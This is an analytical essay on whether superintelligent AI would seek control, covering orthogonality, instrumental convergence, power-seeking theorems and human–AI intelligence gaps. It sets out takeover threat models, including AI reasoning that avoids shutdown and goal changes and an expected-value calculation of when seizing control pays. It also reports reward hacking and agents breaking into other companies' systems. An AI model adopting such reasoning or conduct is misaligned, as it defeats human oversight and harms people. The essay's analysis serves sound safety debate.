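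LeCun has not softened his position as AI has improved. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about OpenAI agents that had broken into the website of another AI company that July. He said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed barriers. Less than two weeks later he told an audience in Seoul that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. This reassurance is about ability and would no longer apply if AI became clever enough, whereas his argument about motives is supposed to hold however clever AI becomes.

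### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make people worry about superintelligence, but he agrees with LeCun that it need not want to dominate. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point.

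Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and a chess program shows why that skill might serve any goal. The program searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same program will search just as deeply for a way to lose.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't affect the main thesis, which is about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that it would be easy to give a superintelligence the goal its makers wanted. Bostrom expects it to be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the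 grains of sand on Boracay, than one with human-like values.

He also argues from evolution that an AI's motives could be stranger than an alien's. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, its offspring or its reputation, but an AI need not care about any of these things.

This supports LeCun's argument, but it also removes a reassurance that people sometimes draw from it. If intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule, it doesn't bring kindness either. The machine that counts sand has no wish to control the people on the beach, but it also has no reason to avoid harming them if they are lying on the sand.

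### Would a cleverer being be kinder?

Some people reject the thesis and think a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. They argue that there are moral truths, just as there are mathematical ones, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them. They also hold that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it. On this view, a superintelligence would behave well, and might treat humans much better than humans treat chickens.

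The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects at least what he calls the practical version of the thesis because, he argues, anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. Pinker argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that improvements in reasoning helped to reduce violence, which is in some tension with his view that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence.

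Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 British people who had taken an IQ test at the age of ten. Each additional 15 points of IQ was associated with 38 percent higher odds of being vegetarian at thirty, or about 20 percent after adjusting for social class and education. This may mean that more intelligent people are kinder to animals, although people also give up meat for their health. But only 366 of the 8,170 called themselves vegetarian, and a third of those said they ate fish or chicken, so nearly all the most intelligent children in the study must have grown up to eat meat.

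Bostrom's reply to the argument from moral truth starts with the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could believe every moral truth and not act on any of them. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or an extremely intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that would move it to act.

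He illustrates the second possibility with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays. If full rationality requires more than skill at planning, an AI could plan well without being fully rational.

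Someone can understand a value without holding it. An anthropologist can explain why the Huaulu of Indonesia refuse to eat chickens, predict what would offend them, and still eat chicken at home. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders to pick out acts that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Those with higher overall scores for psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and lack of remorse, did about as well as the others, although some particular psychopathic traits were associated with worse answers. Knowing which acts people consider wrong is evidently not enough to stop someone from committing them.

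This also answers much of Aaronson's worry. Education can improve people by showing them what follows from things they care about. Someone who learns how hens live in battery cages may stop buying the eggs, but only because she already minded suffering. An agent that cared only about counting sand would not change its behavior after learning the same facts.

Part of Aaronson's objection survives. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind can be both brilliant and indifferent, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both claims are compatible with knowledge and decency usually going together in the kinds of AI that people actually build, especially if those systems learn from human writing. That may be the case, but it would be a fact about how people make AI and would need its own evidence.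 Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not protect humans, since it might condemn how we treat chickens.

### A different route to control

LeCun, Pinker and Bostrom are right that a drive to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence, and the intent reading fails if it depends on that step. But this does less to answer fears of AI than LeCun and Pinker suggest, because most researchers who expect a takeover don't rely on the step either. LeCun had written that an AI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent" to take over the world. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of an AI safety institute, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was about goals that do harm incidentally.

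The public quarrel between the blogger Scott Alexander and Pinker in autumn 2026 has the same mismatch. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker replied by letter. Alexander responded with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which first defends the idea that AI systems can be ranked by intelligence and will eventually pass humans. If he is right, this supports the claim that the intelligence gap will be large, but it doesn't show what the AI will want. Pinker then opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker finds such forecasts hard to take seriously. But the AI in that passage has no alpha-male psychology. It has been covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, and it kills people because they have become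 "too much of an impediment".

Russell made a similar point to LeCun and Zador in 2019, in a public exchange about their article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The dispute was about instrumental convergence, which is also Hinton's reason for expecting AI to seek control. Comparisons with hens and elephants can't settle that dispute, and neither can the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only final goals.

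## Could an AI seek control without any desire to dominate?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. If it is true, an AI could seek control over people without any drive to dominate, much as farmers control chickens because they want eggs. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom developed it in 2012, in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis.

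The argument starts from an AI with some final goal, and it isn't supposed to matter much which one. Bostrom's stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

1. The AI will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off.
2. It will make more if it still wants paperclips tomorrow, so it has a reason to stop people changing its goal.
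3. Better plans and better machines produce more paperclips, so it has a reason to improve its own thinking and its technology.
4. Money, energy and raw materials all help, so it has a reason to gather them.
5. People might interfere with any of this, so it has a reason to gain power over people.

Nearly all of this would still apply if the AI wanted to calculate digits of pi instead. Bostrom calls a means convergent if its "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that power as such plays little part in the papers by Omohundro and Bostrom. Later writers made it central because survival, resources and knowledge can all count as forms of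 power.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI would seek power over people. An AI can keep running and earn money without harming anyone. It has a reason to overpower people only if it expects them to get in its way and has no easier way around them.

### Hinton's carbon dioxide example

Hinton makes the argument more informally. In August 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its pursuit of control. He explained the worry more fully in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, which Ma summarises. Hinton imagined an AI tasked with reducing the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI, he said, would conclude that the best way to do this is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide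 so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

Russell's cancer machine and the story of King Midas are both about requests carried out too literally. Hinton concedes that more intelligence makes this kind of mistake less likely. In this respect, a wider intelligence gap would make people safer.

But the AI also has to care about what people meant. Hinton said that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. That goal could be to do what users intended, in which case the AI will leave people alone once it understands their intentions. But if the goal is to lower the reading on a carbon dioxide meter, the AI can understand its users perfectly and still ignore their intentions, except when predicting whether they will try to stop it. Hinton added that an AI might also protect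 itself to finish its task.

He thinks even an AI that wished people well might take control. He said a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people out of the way only when its task required it. But if it were much smarter than people, he said, it would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

A father who is late getting his toddler to school might put the boy's shoes on for him, because he can do it in one minute and the boy would take ten. He has no wish to dominate the boy. A superintelligence that ran a hospital or an electricity grid might take over human decisions for a similar reason, and people might be glad of the results. But if AI systems came to run most important things this way, and kept control after people had asked for it back, that would be an AI takeover.

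The intelligence gap partly explains why the father steps in, since he is so much faster than his son. But he also has to care more about arriving on time than about letting his son learn, and a father with different priorities would wait.

### One outcome or three

A hypothetical example shows why an agent's exact goal might matter less than one would expect. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows how the agent ranks the four outcomes, so assume that every ranking is equally likely. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the agent's favourite. Going right is best if the favourite is B, C or D, so it is best three times in four.

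The agent in this example doesn't value power, or even having options. It usually goes right because its favourite outcome is usually there. Suppose A is what happens if people switch the agent off, and the outcomes on the right are things it could bring about if it stayed on. Most rankings of the outcomes then favour staying on. With 99 outcomes on the right, 99 in 100 rankings would.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and each state gives the agent some amount of reward. The agent can see everything about its situation and follows an optimal policy, which means it always acts to get the most reward in the long run. A discount rate between 0 and 1 determines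 how much later rewards count, from almost nothing near 0 to almost as much as immediate rewards near 1.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure how much power an agent has in a state s, they calculate how well it could do from there on average if its rewards were random:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, and V\* is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

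In the example with four outcomes, suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it chooses. An agent stuck in A has a power of 1/2, because that is the average value of one random number. An agent that can still choose between B, C and D has a power of 3/4, because that is the average value of the highest of three random numbers.

The theorems cover much more complicated worlds. If everything an agent could do from state A has a counterpart it could do from state B, even one involving different states, then B gives the agent at least as much power as A for most reward functions. If A and B also lead into separate parts of the world, moving to B, the state with more options, is at least as likely to be the best choice as moving to A.

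"Most" here means that if you rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions will favour the state with more options as will favour the one with fewer. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

Turner's plainer explanation of the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, applies it to the game Pac-Man. Touching a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities, so most goals favour avoiding the ghosts. The post also explains some limits, including that agents don't gather power for ever, just as people don't earn money without ever spending it. How much power an action brings can also depend on the agent's patience. For example, if one flatmate chooses where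 to get ice cream today and the other chooses where they will live next year, the first has more power in the short term and the second has more in the long term. In one small world described in the post, with rewards drawn in a particular way, about 91 percent of goals favour a dead end over a path that leaves another choice.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) addressed a bigger limitation, that trained AI systems may be far from optimal at collecting reward. They found that many less perfect ways of making decisions are "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing their settings can point them at different outcomes, and they argue that these tend to seek power too. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to the earlier post, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that the mathematics was correct but that the post gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the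 theorems, the agent is trying to get reward, but in practice developers use reward to shape a system during training, and the finished system may want something else.

The theorems support only the claim that an AI with randomly chosen goals would usually have a reason to keep its options open. How developers train an AI affects whether its goals are anything like random.

### When an attempt would pay

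Keeping options open is also much less drastic than trying to overpower humanity, which might fail. To account for that risk, suppose an AI can either comply with what people want or try to take control. By the standards of its own goals, complying is worth 0.9, successful control is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its average value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The AI therefore does better by trying to take control only if its chance of success is greater than 0.9.

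| What complying is worth to the AI | When an attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | If the chance of success is above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | If the chance of success is above 0.9 |
| 1 | Never |

Suppose an AI becomes more intelligent while its goals stay the same, and better planning raises its chance of successfully taking control from 0.3 to 0.95. If it values success at 1, failure at 0 and complying at 0.9, it would have complied before but would now try to take control. An AI that values complying at 1 would still have no reason to try. A wider intelligence gap therefore doesn't give an AI new goals, but it can give an already misaligned AI a reason to seek control.

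This suggests that a slightly misaligned AI could be more than slightly dangerous. The AI that values complying at 0.9 is nearly satisfied with what people let it do. While its chance of success is low, it may behave just like an AI that is fully satisfied. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence about what it would do if it became much more capable.

An attempt to take control could be more attractive if people merely retrained the AI after a failure. Failure might then be worth 0.5 to it instead of 0, and the AI that values complying at 0.9 would need a chance of success above 0.8 rather than 0.9. But greater intelligence might make complying more valuable, because a cleverer AI could achieve more within the rules. An AI that cared about people might also value control less if it had to take it against their wishes, and could then prefer complying even if it were certain to succeed.

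### What random goals would favour

The example with four outcomes makes instrumental convergence look strong, but a real AI would have many more actions to choose from. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow investigates how much anyone could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence with random desires. Gallow gives each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia would like it. The average is the same for every world, and numbers above it are as likely as numbers equally far below it. Knowing one world's number doesn't help predict the others. Sia chooses whatever it expects to satisfy its desires best.

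In a one-off choice between two actions, this gives no prediction. Sia is equally likely to prefer either action, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena, because for every set of desires that favours the power station, an equally likely set favours the dance.

When there are more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one with predictable results. The value of an action that could lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling, while the value of an action that leads to one particular world is a single random number, which is more often very high or very low. Sia picks the action with the highest value, and a very high value is more likely to come from a predictable action. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses between three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and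 29 percent.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that would lead it to choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its present desires, so if each result is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.

Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are 100 prizes, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the first is its favourite, so it will almost certainly wait on the first day. The reasoning is the same as in the example with A, B, C and D.

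The bias towards waiting is very strong in this game, but Gallow doubts that we can learn much from it about survival or human extinction. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia will probably play, because many more of its possible plans begin with playing. An agent can therefore favour having more choices and still take serious risks of dying. It is also not obvious that getting rid of humans would leave Sia with more choices, because people often force decisions on an agent and a world without them might contain fewer.

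Gallow adds that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but doesn't support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

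One good reply is that control may be the first step in many plans. In the prize game, waiting is the first step in 99 different plans, so its probability is the sum of theirs, while picking 500,000,000 is a single choice. Similarly, if an AI needed control before it could do most of the things it might want, it could be likely to seek control even though each plan was unlikely. But showing that an AI would need control first requires evidence about what it could do without it, which the prize game can't provide.

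A stronger reply is that nobody is likely to build anything like Sia. Its desires range over every detail of history, so it might care intensely about the order in which leaves fall from a tree. Companies want AI systems that can design drugs, run factories and complete other long projects. Nearly all of these goals require energy, computers and time, so these systems should have a much stronger reason than Sia to gather resources.

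That seems right, but someone who gives this reply no longer claims that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power. The argument now depends on which goals developers give their systems, and developers might include goals that count against taking resources from people.

### Power that nobody can rank

Some definitions of power make instrumental convergence true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, more of it is always useful. Gallow points out that free birthday candles are never a disadvantage either, but nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard them.

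Tarsney defines power in a way that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, or a wider range of probabilities of those results. He then considers an agent with random goals and makes fewer assumptions than Gallow about how those goals are distributed. If one option offers everything another does and something extra, the agent is more likely to choose the option with the extra. If an option improves the agent's prospects whatever the agent wants, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

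Survival fits this definition well because a destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, while a surviving one can still choose to do nothing. Free information also fits because an agent can always ignore it.

In most real choices, however, an agent gains some abilities and loses others. Tarsney proves that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose. The example below applies the proof to four holiday destinations.

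One travel company lets its customer rule out a destination and then picks one of the other three at random. A rival lets the customer name a favourite, then picks it with probability 1/2 and each of the other three with probability 1/6. The table gives the customer's chance of a good holiday.

| Customer | Rules out one destination | Names a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every destination but one | 1 | 5/6 |
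| Likes only one destination | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased customer should choose the first company, and the fussy one should choose the second. We can't say which company gives its customers more power without knowing something about what those customers want. An AI may likewise have to choose between protecting itself against its worst outcomes and improving its chances of the best one. Someone who doesn't know its goals can't predict which it will prefer.

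This problem largely disappears if the AI has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A third company that let customers choose their destination would be at least as good for everyone as the other two. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI that could realistically dominate the world than about one with many powerful rivals. For an AI with such rivals, seeking power would usually be risky and might rule out other things it wants.

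If this is right, the intelligence gap affects an AI's motives as well as its odds of success. When the gap is wide enough to put near-absolute power within the AI's reach, an outsider can be more confident that this power would suit the AI's goal, whatever it is, even though the gap doesn't give the AI that goal.

But an agent can prefer absolute power to every other position and still decide not to seek it. Tarsney allows for this when seeking power has serious drawbacks or the agent already has very good prospects. The easily pleased holidaymaker is certain of a good holiday with the first company and would gain nothing from complete control. An AI that could achieve nearly everything it wanted by complying would be in a similar position, and would risk an attempt to take power only if success was close to certain.

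Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Power becomes a threat when the parties want different things and won't give way, so an AI's power threatens people only if its goals conflict with theirs.

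### Would an AI actually go after power?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear an AI takeover often move too quickly from the usefulness of power to the pursuit of it. He distinguishes three claims that Bostrom's definition and later arguments tend to run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
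- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the case for expecting an AI takeover depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, far fewer would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

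Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first. Some people reply that gaining power would be easier for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants. That is true of some drawbacks, such as time away from a favourite activity, but the risk of failure also depends on ability, and greater intelligence could reduce it.

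The usual argument for the strongest claim is that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but probably harmless. To take over the world, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed every other concern.

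Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One simple agent, rewarded for having no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

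This is good evidence that language models understand what people would object to, as Hinton's concession about a "really smart" AI suggests. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system can know that something is wrong without that knowledge affecting how it acts. To learn what AI systems would do, people would have to observe them in situations where the systems would benefit from breaking the rules.

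Thorstad also has three objections to how Turner and colleagues use their theorems. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to take over, but not why it wanted to. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they conjecture this rather than prove it.

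In another objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI does nothing but count sheep. The AI can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it has more options than the world outside, so by the reasoning in the theorems most reward functions would favour going there. If that prediction is good, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent might regard all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict whether an AI will avoid shutdown.

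This objection seems to defeat an argument that relies only on counting. The best reply is to be more specific about the AI's goals. An AI that wants to cure diseases or make paperclips has no use for a thousand ways of counting sheep, because none of them cures a disease or makes a paperclip. It therefore has the same reason to stay out of Dreamland as it has to avoid shutdown. But this reply applies only to an AI with goals in the outside world, so it can't show that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek control.

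Thorstad's remaining objection is to judging how an agent is likely to behave by randomly shuffling its goals. Suppose he could help an old lady across the road or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, even if most shuffles of its values would favour harming them.

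Thorstad is right that the number of possible goals doesn't tell us which goals are probable. But his examples start with a person who already cares about bank customers and old ladies. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't make an AI care about people, so that concern would have to come from elsewhere, presumably its training. If training makes an AI care enough about people, the AI may refuse to take over even when it could. If training only partly succeeds, the AI may be more like the one that values complying at 0.9, which behaves well until it is capable enough to expect a takeover to succeed.

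Thorstad also argues that the case for this risk should be strong enough to justify the attention governments give it. But people can have good reason to prepare for a disaster that nobody has shown to be likely. Tarsney says that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and we can't estimate it from instrumental convergence alone.

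The bank robbery example also makes seeking power look like a single act that an agent with ordinary scruples would recognise as wrong. But Hinton's AI could take over decisions one at a time, because it makes each one faster or better than people do. An AI that would refuse to overthrow a government might still see nothing wrong with overruling a slow committee.

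## Does a large intelligence gap settle who is in control?

An AI that wanted control would still have to get it, and Hinton doubts that people could stop it. On the podcast Big Technology in 2026, he asked the host, Alex Kantrowitz, how many cases he knew of where something much less smart controls something much smarter. Kantrowitz answered "Zero", according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay about the interview. Hinton has allowed one exception, a baby's control of its mother. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling it "the only model we have", and he told Zhao (2025) much the same a few months later.

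If less intelligent things almost never control more intelligent ones, people shouldn't expect to control a superintelligence. The superintelligence wouldn't necessarily control people, though, because often neither side controls the other, as in Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants do not rule gnats. A forum post called *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which still kill some of them.

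Elephants have presumably never wanted to rule gnats, so a better test is a case in which the more intelligent side tried to take control. In November 1932, the Australian army sent soldiers with two machine guns against about 20,000 emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups, and by mid-December the soldiers had claimed fewer than a thousand kills. Most cities also still have rats, though city dwellers have wanted to get rid of them for centuries.

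These failures happened partly because people weren't willing to spend more or do more harm. Western Australia did better when it paid a bounty for each dead emu, and a city could surely kill more rats if it were willing to poison pets and children too. An AI that needed neither clean air nor safe food would have fewer reasons to hold back. Still, the emus and rats show that a far more intelligent side can want control and fail to get it by the means it is willing to use.

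### When the less intelligent side is in charge

The intelligence gap between a mother and her newborn is at least as wide as the one between a farmer and a hen, since a day-old chick can already find its own food. The baby has some influence over its mother because she cares about it and can't ignore it when it cries. It can wake her up, but she has the decisive power, including over where they live, what it eats and whether it gets vaccinated. A superintelligence that looked after people in this way would control them, as a kind owner controls a dog.

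Parasites are a better counterexample to Hinton's rule. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single cell with no brain, can reproduce sexually only in cats. Rats that carry it lose some of their fear of the smell of cats, though biologists disagree about how much this matters in the wild. The guinea worm does something similar to people. The female grows up to a metre long under the skin and then causes a burning blister, usually on the leg. Many people cool the leg in a pond, where the worm releases its larvae. Despite the huge gap in intelligence, the worm influenced human behaviour in this way for thousands of years, because natural selection had given it a method that worked on human bodies.

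People stopped most Guinea worm infections once they understood how the worm spread. There is still no vaccine or cure, but health workers taught villagers to filter their drinking water and keep infected people out of ponds. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. Developers who relied on a hidden weakness to restrain a superintelligence would be in a similar position to the worm, and the superintelligence probably wouldn't take thousands of years to find the weakness.

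Politicians give orders to experts, but the intelligence gap between them is small. Grace notes that elected representatives seem to be slightly smarter than average, and the experts' advantage is mostly knowledge of one subject. In July 1945, 70 scientists from the atomic bomb project signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than three weeks later, and Truman probably never saw the petition.

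The scientists who built the bomb could not decide how it was used. The government paid for the laboratories, commanded the aircraft and could replace any individual scientist, and most of the scientists accepted its right to decide. But experts often steer politicians by choosing which options to show them, and a politician much less intelligent than the adviser would have more trouble noticing this.

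Grace also discusses corporations. A large company can do things no single judge could, and its goals don't fully match the public's, but courts can fine it or break it up. They can do this largely because the company depends on people. Its managers can go to prison, its staff can resign or report it, and it needs the courts to enforce its contracts. The judge also has the state behind her, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even this control is imperfect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions the tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

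An AI that wanted control against people's wishes would lack a mother's reason for giving way to her child. The restraint most likely to work on it is dependence on the people it would have to defy, which also restrains scientists and companies. That would protect people only until AI systems could replace human workers.

### What put humans ahead of chimpanzees

Comparisons with animals may also exaggerate how wide the gap could become. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the human advantage over chimpanzees came from two changes that can happen only once. Humans acquired symbolic language and began to improve on the technology of earlier generations. Chimpanzees do neither, although they beat people on some tests of working memory.

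Vinding calls some differences between humans and other animals "zero-to-one" differences. An AI could improve on human physics, perhaps greatly, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. A chimpanzee can't understand a parliament at all, but people can already work out a fair amount about any future machine, including that it will have limited energy and can't send signals faster than light. Vinding adds that much of the human lead is recent. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but had nobody to teach them.

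Unlike chickens, people can see a danger coming, tell one another about it and organise against it. This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above chickens.

Vinding also uses chess to question how much better than the best humans a player could be. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner starts at around 300, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. By this measure, Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

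But the same numbers show how little comfort this gives. If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The rating difference d between Carlsen and a perfect player is about 718, so he would score roughly 1.6 points in 100 games. An opponent can be fairly close to the best human on Vinding's scale and still win almost every time. The capability reading therefore requires only a gap wide enough to decide the contest, even if it is narrower than the one between people and chickens.

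People have also lost control to others no more intelligent than themselves. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army numbered in the tens of thousands. The Incas had language, engineers and a well-organised state, but a civil war had just weakened the empire, and the Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and, later, many local allies. The Incas understood quite well what the Spaniards wanted but still lost their empire, though their last stronghold held out until 1572.

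### One AI or a civilisation of them

Grace agrees with Vinding that human power is mostly collective. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is no cleverer than Alice, but his society has saved up the discoveries of everyone who lived between them. A modern person alone in a forest without tools would have trouble catching even one junglefowl.

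If this is right, an AI somewhat smarter than any person would not automatically be a match for humanity. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it. The fair comparison is between AI systems and a whole civilisation, which would have AI tools of its own. Much of what a person can do also depends on what others allow. People could refuse to let AI systems own property, hold office or make important decisions, especially if they didn't trust them.

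But the AI side doesn't have to be a single system either. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and Hinton stresses that the copies can pool what they learn. Each copy studies different data and calculates how to adjust the connection strengths in its network. All the copies then adopt the average of those adjustments, so each gains from what the others saw. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is much slower. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks her argument changes how AI systems might outperform humans but doesn't make it less likely that they will.

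Speed could matter as much as numbers. A commenter on the forum post about chimpanzees imagines waking up for only one day a month. That person would live through four months in a decade, and would probably be overwhelmed by the news within a few waking days. People might have a similar experience in a world full of AI systems that thought thirty times as fast as humans.

AI has advanced enormously since Grace wrote in August 2022. AI systems have solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that human experts had left open for decades. Madison Mills of Axios writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent. AI also does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's codebase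 in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). AI agents already act in large groups. In July, hundreds of OpenAI test agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face.

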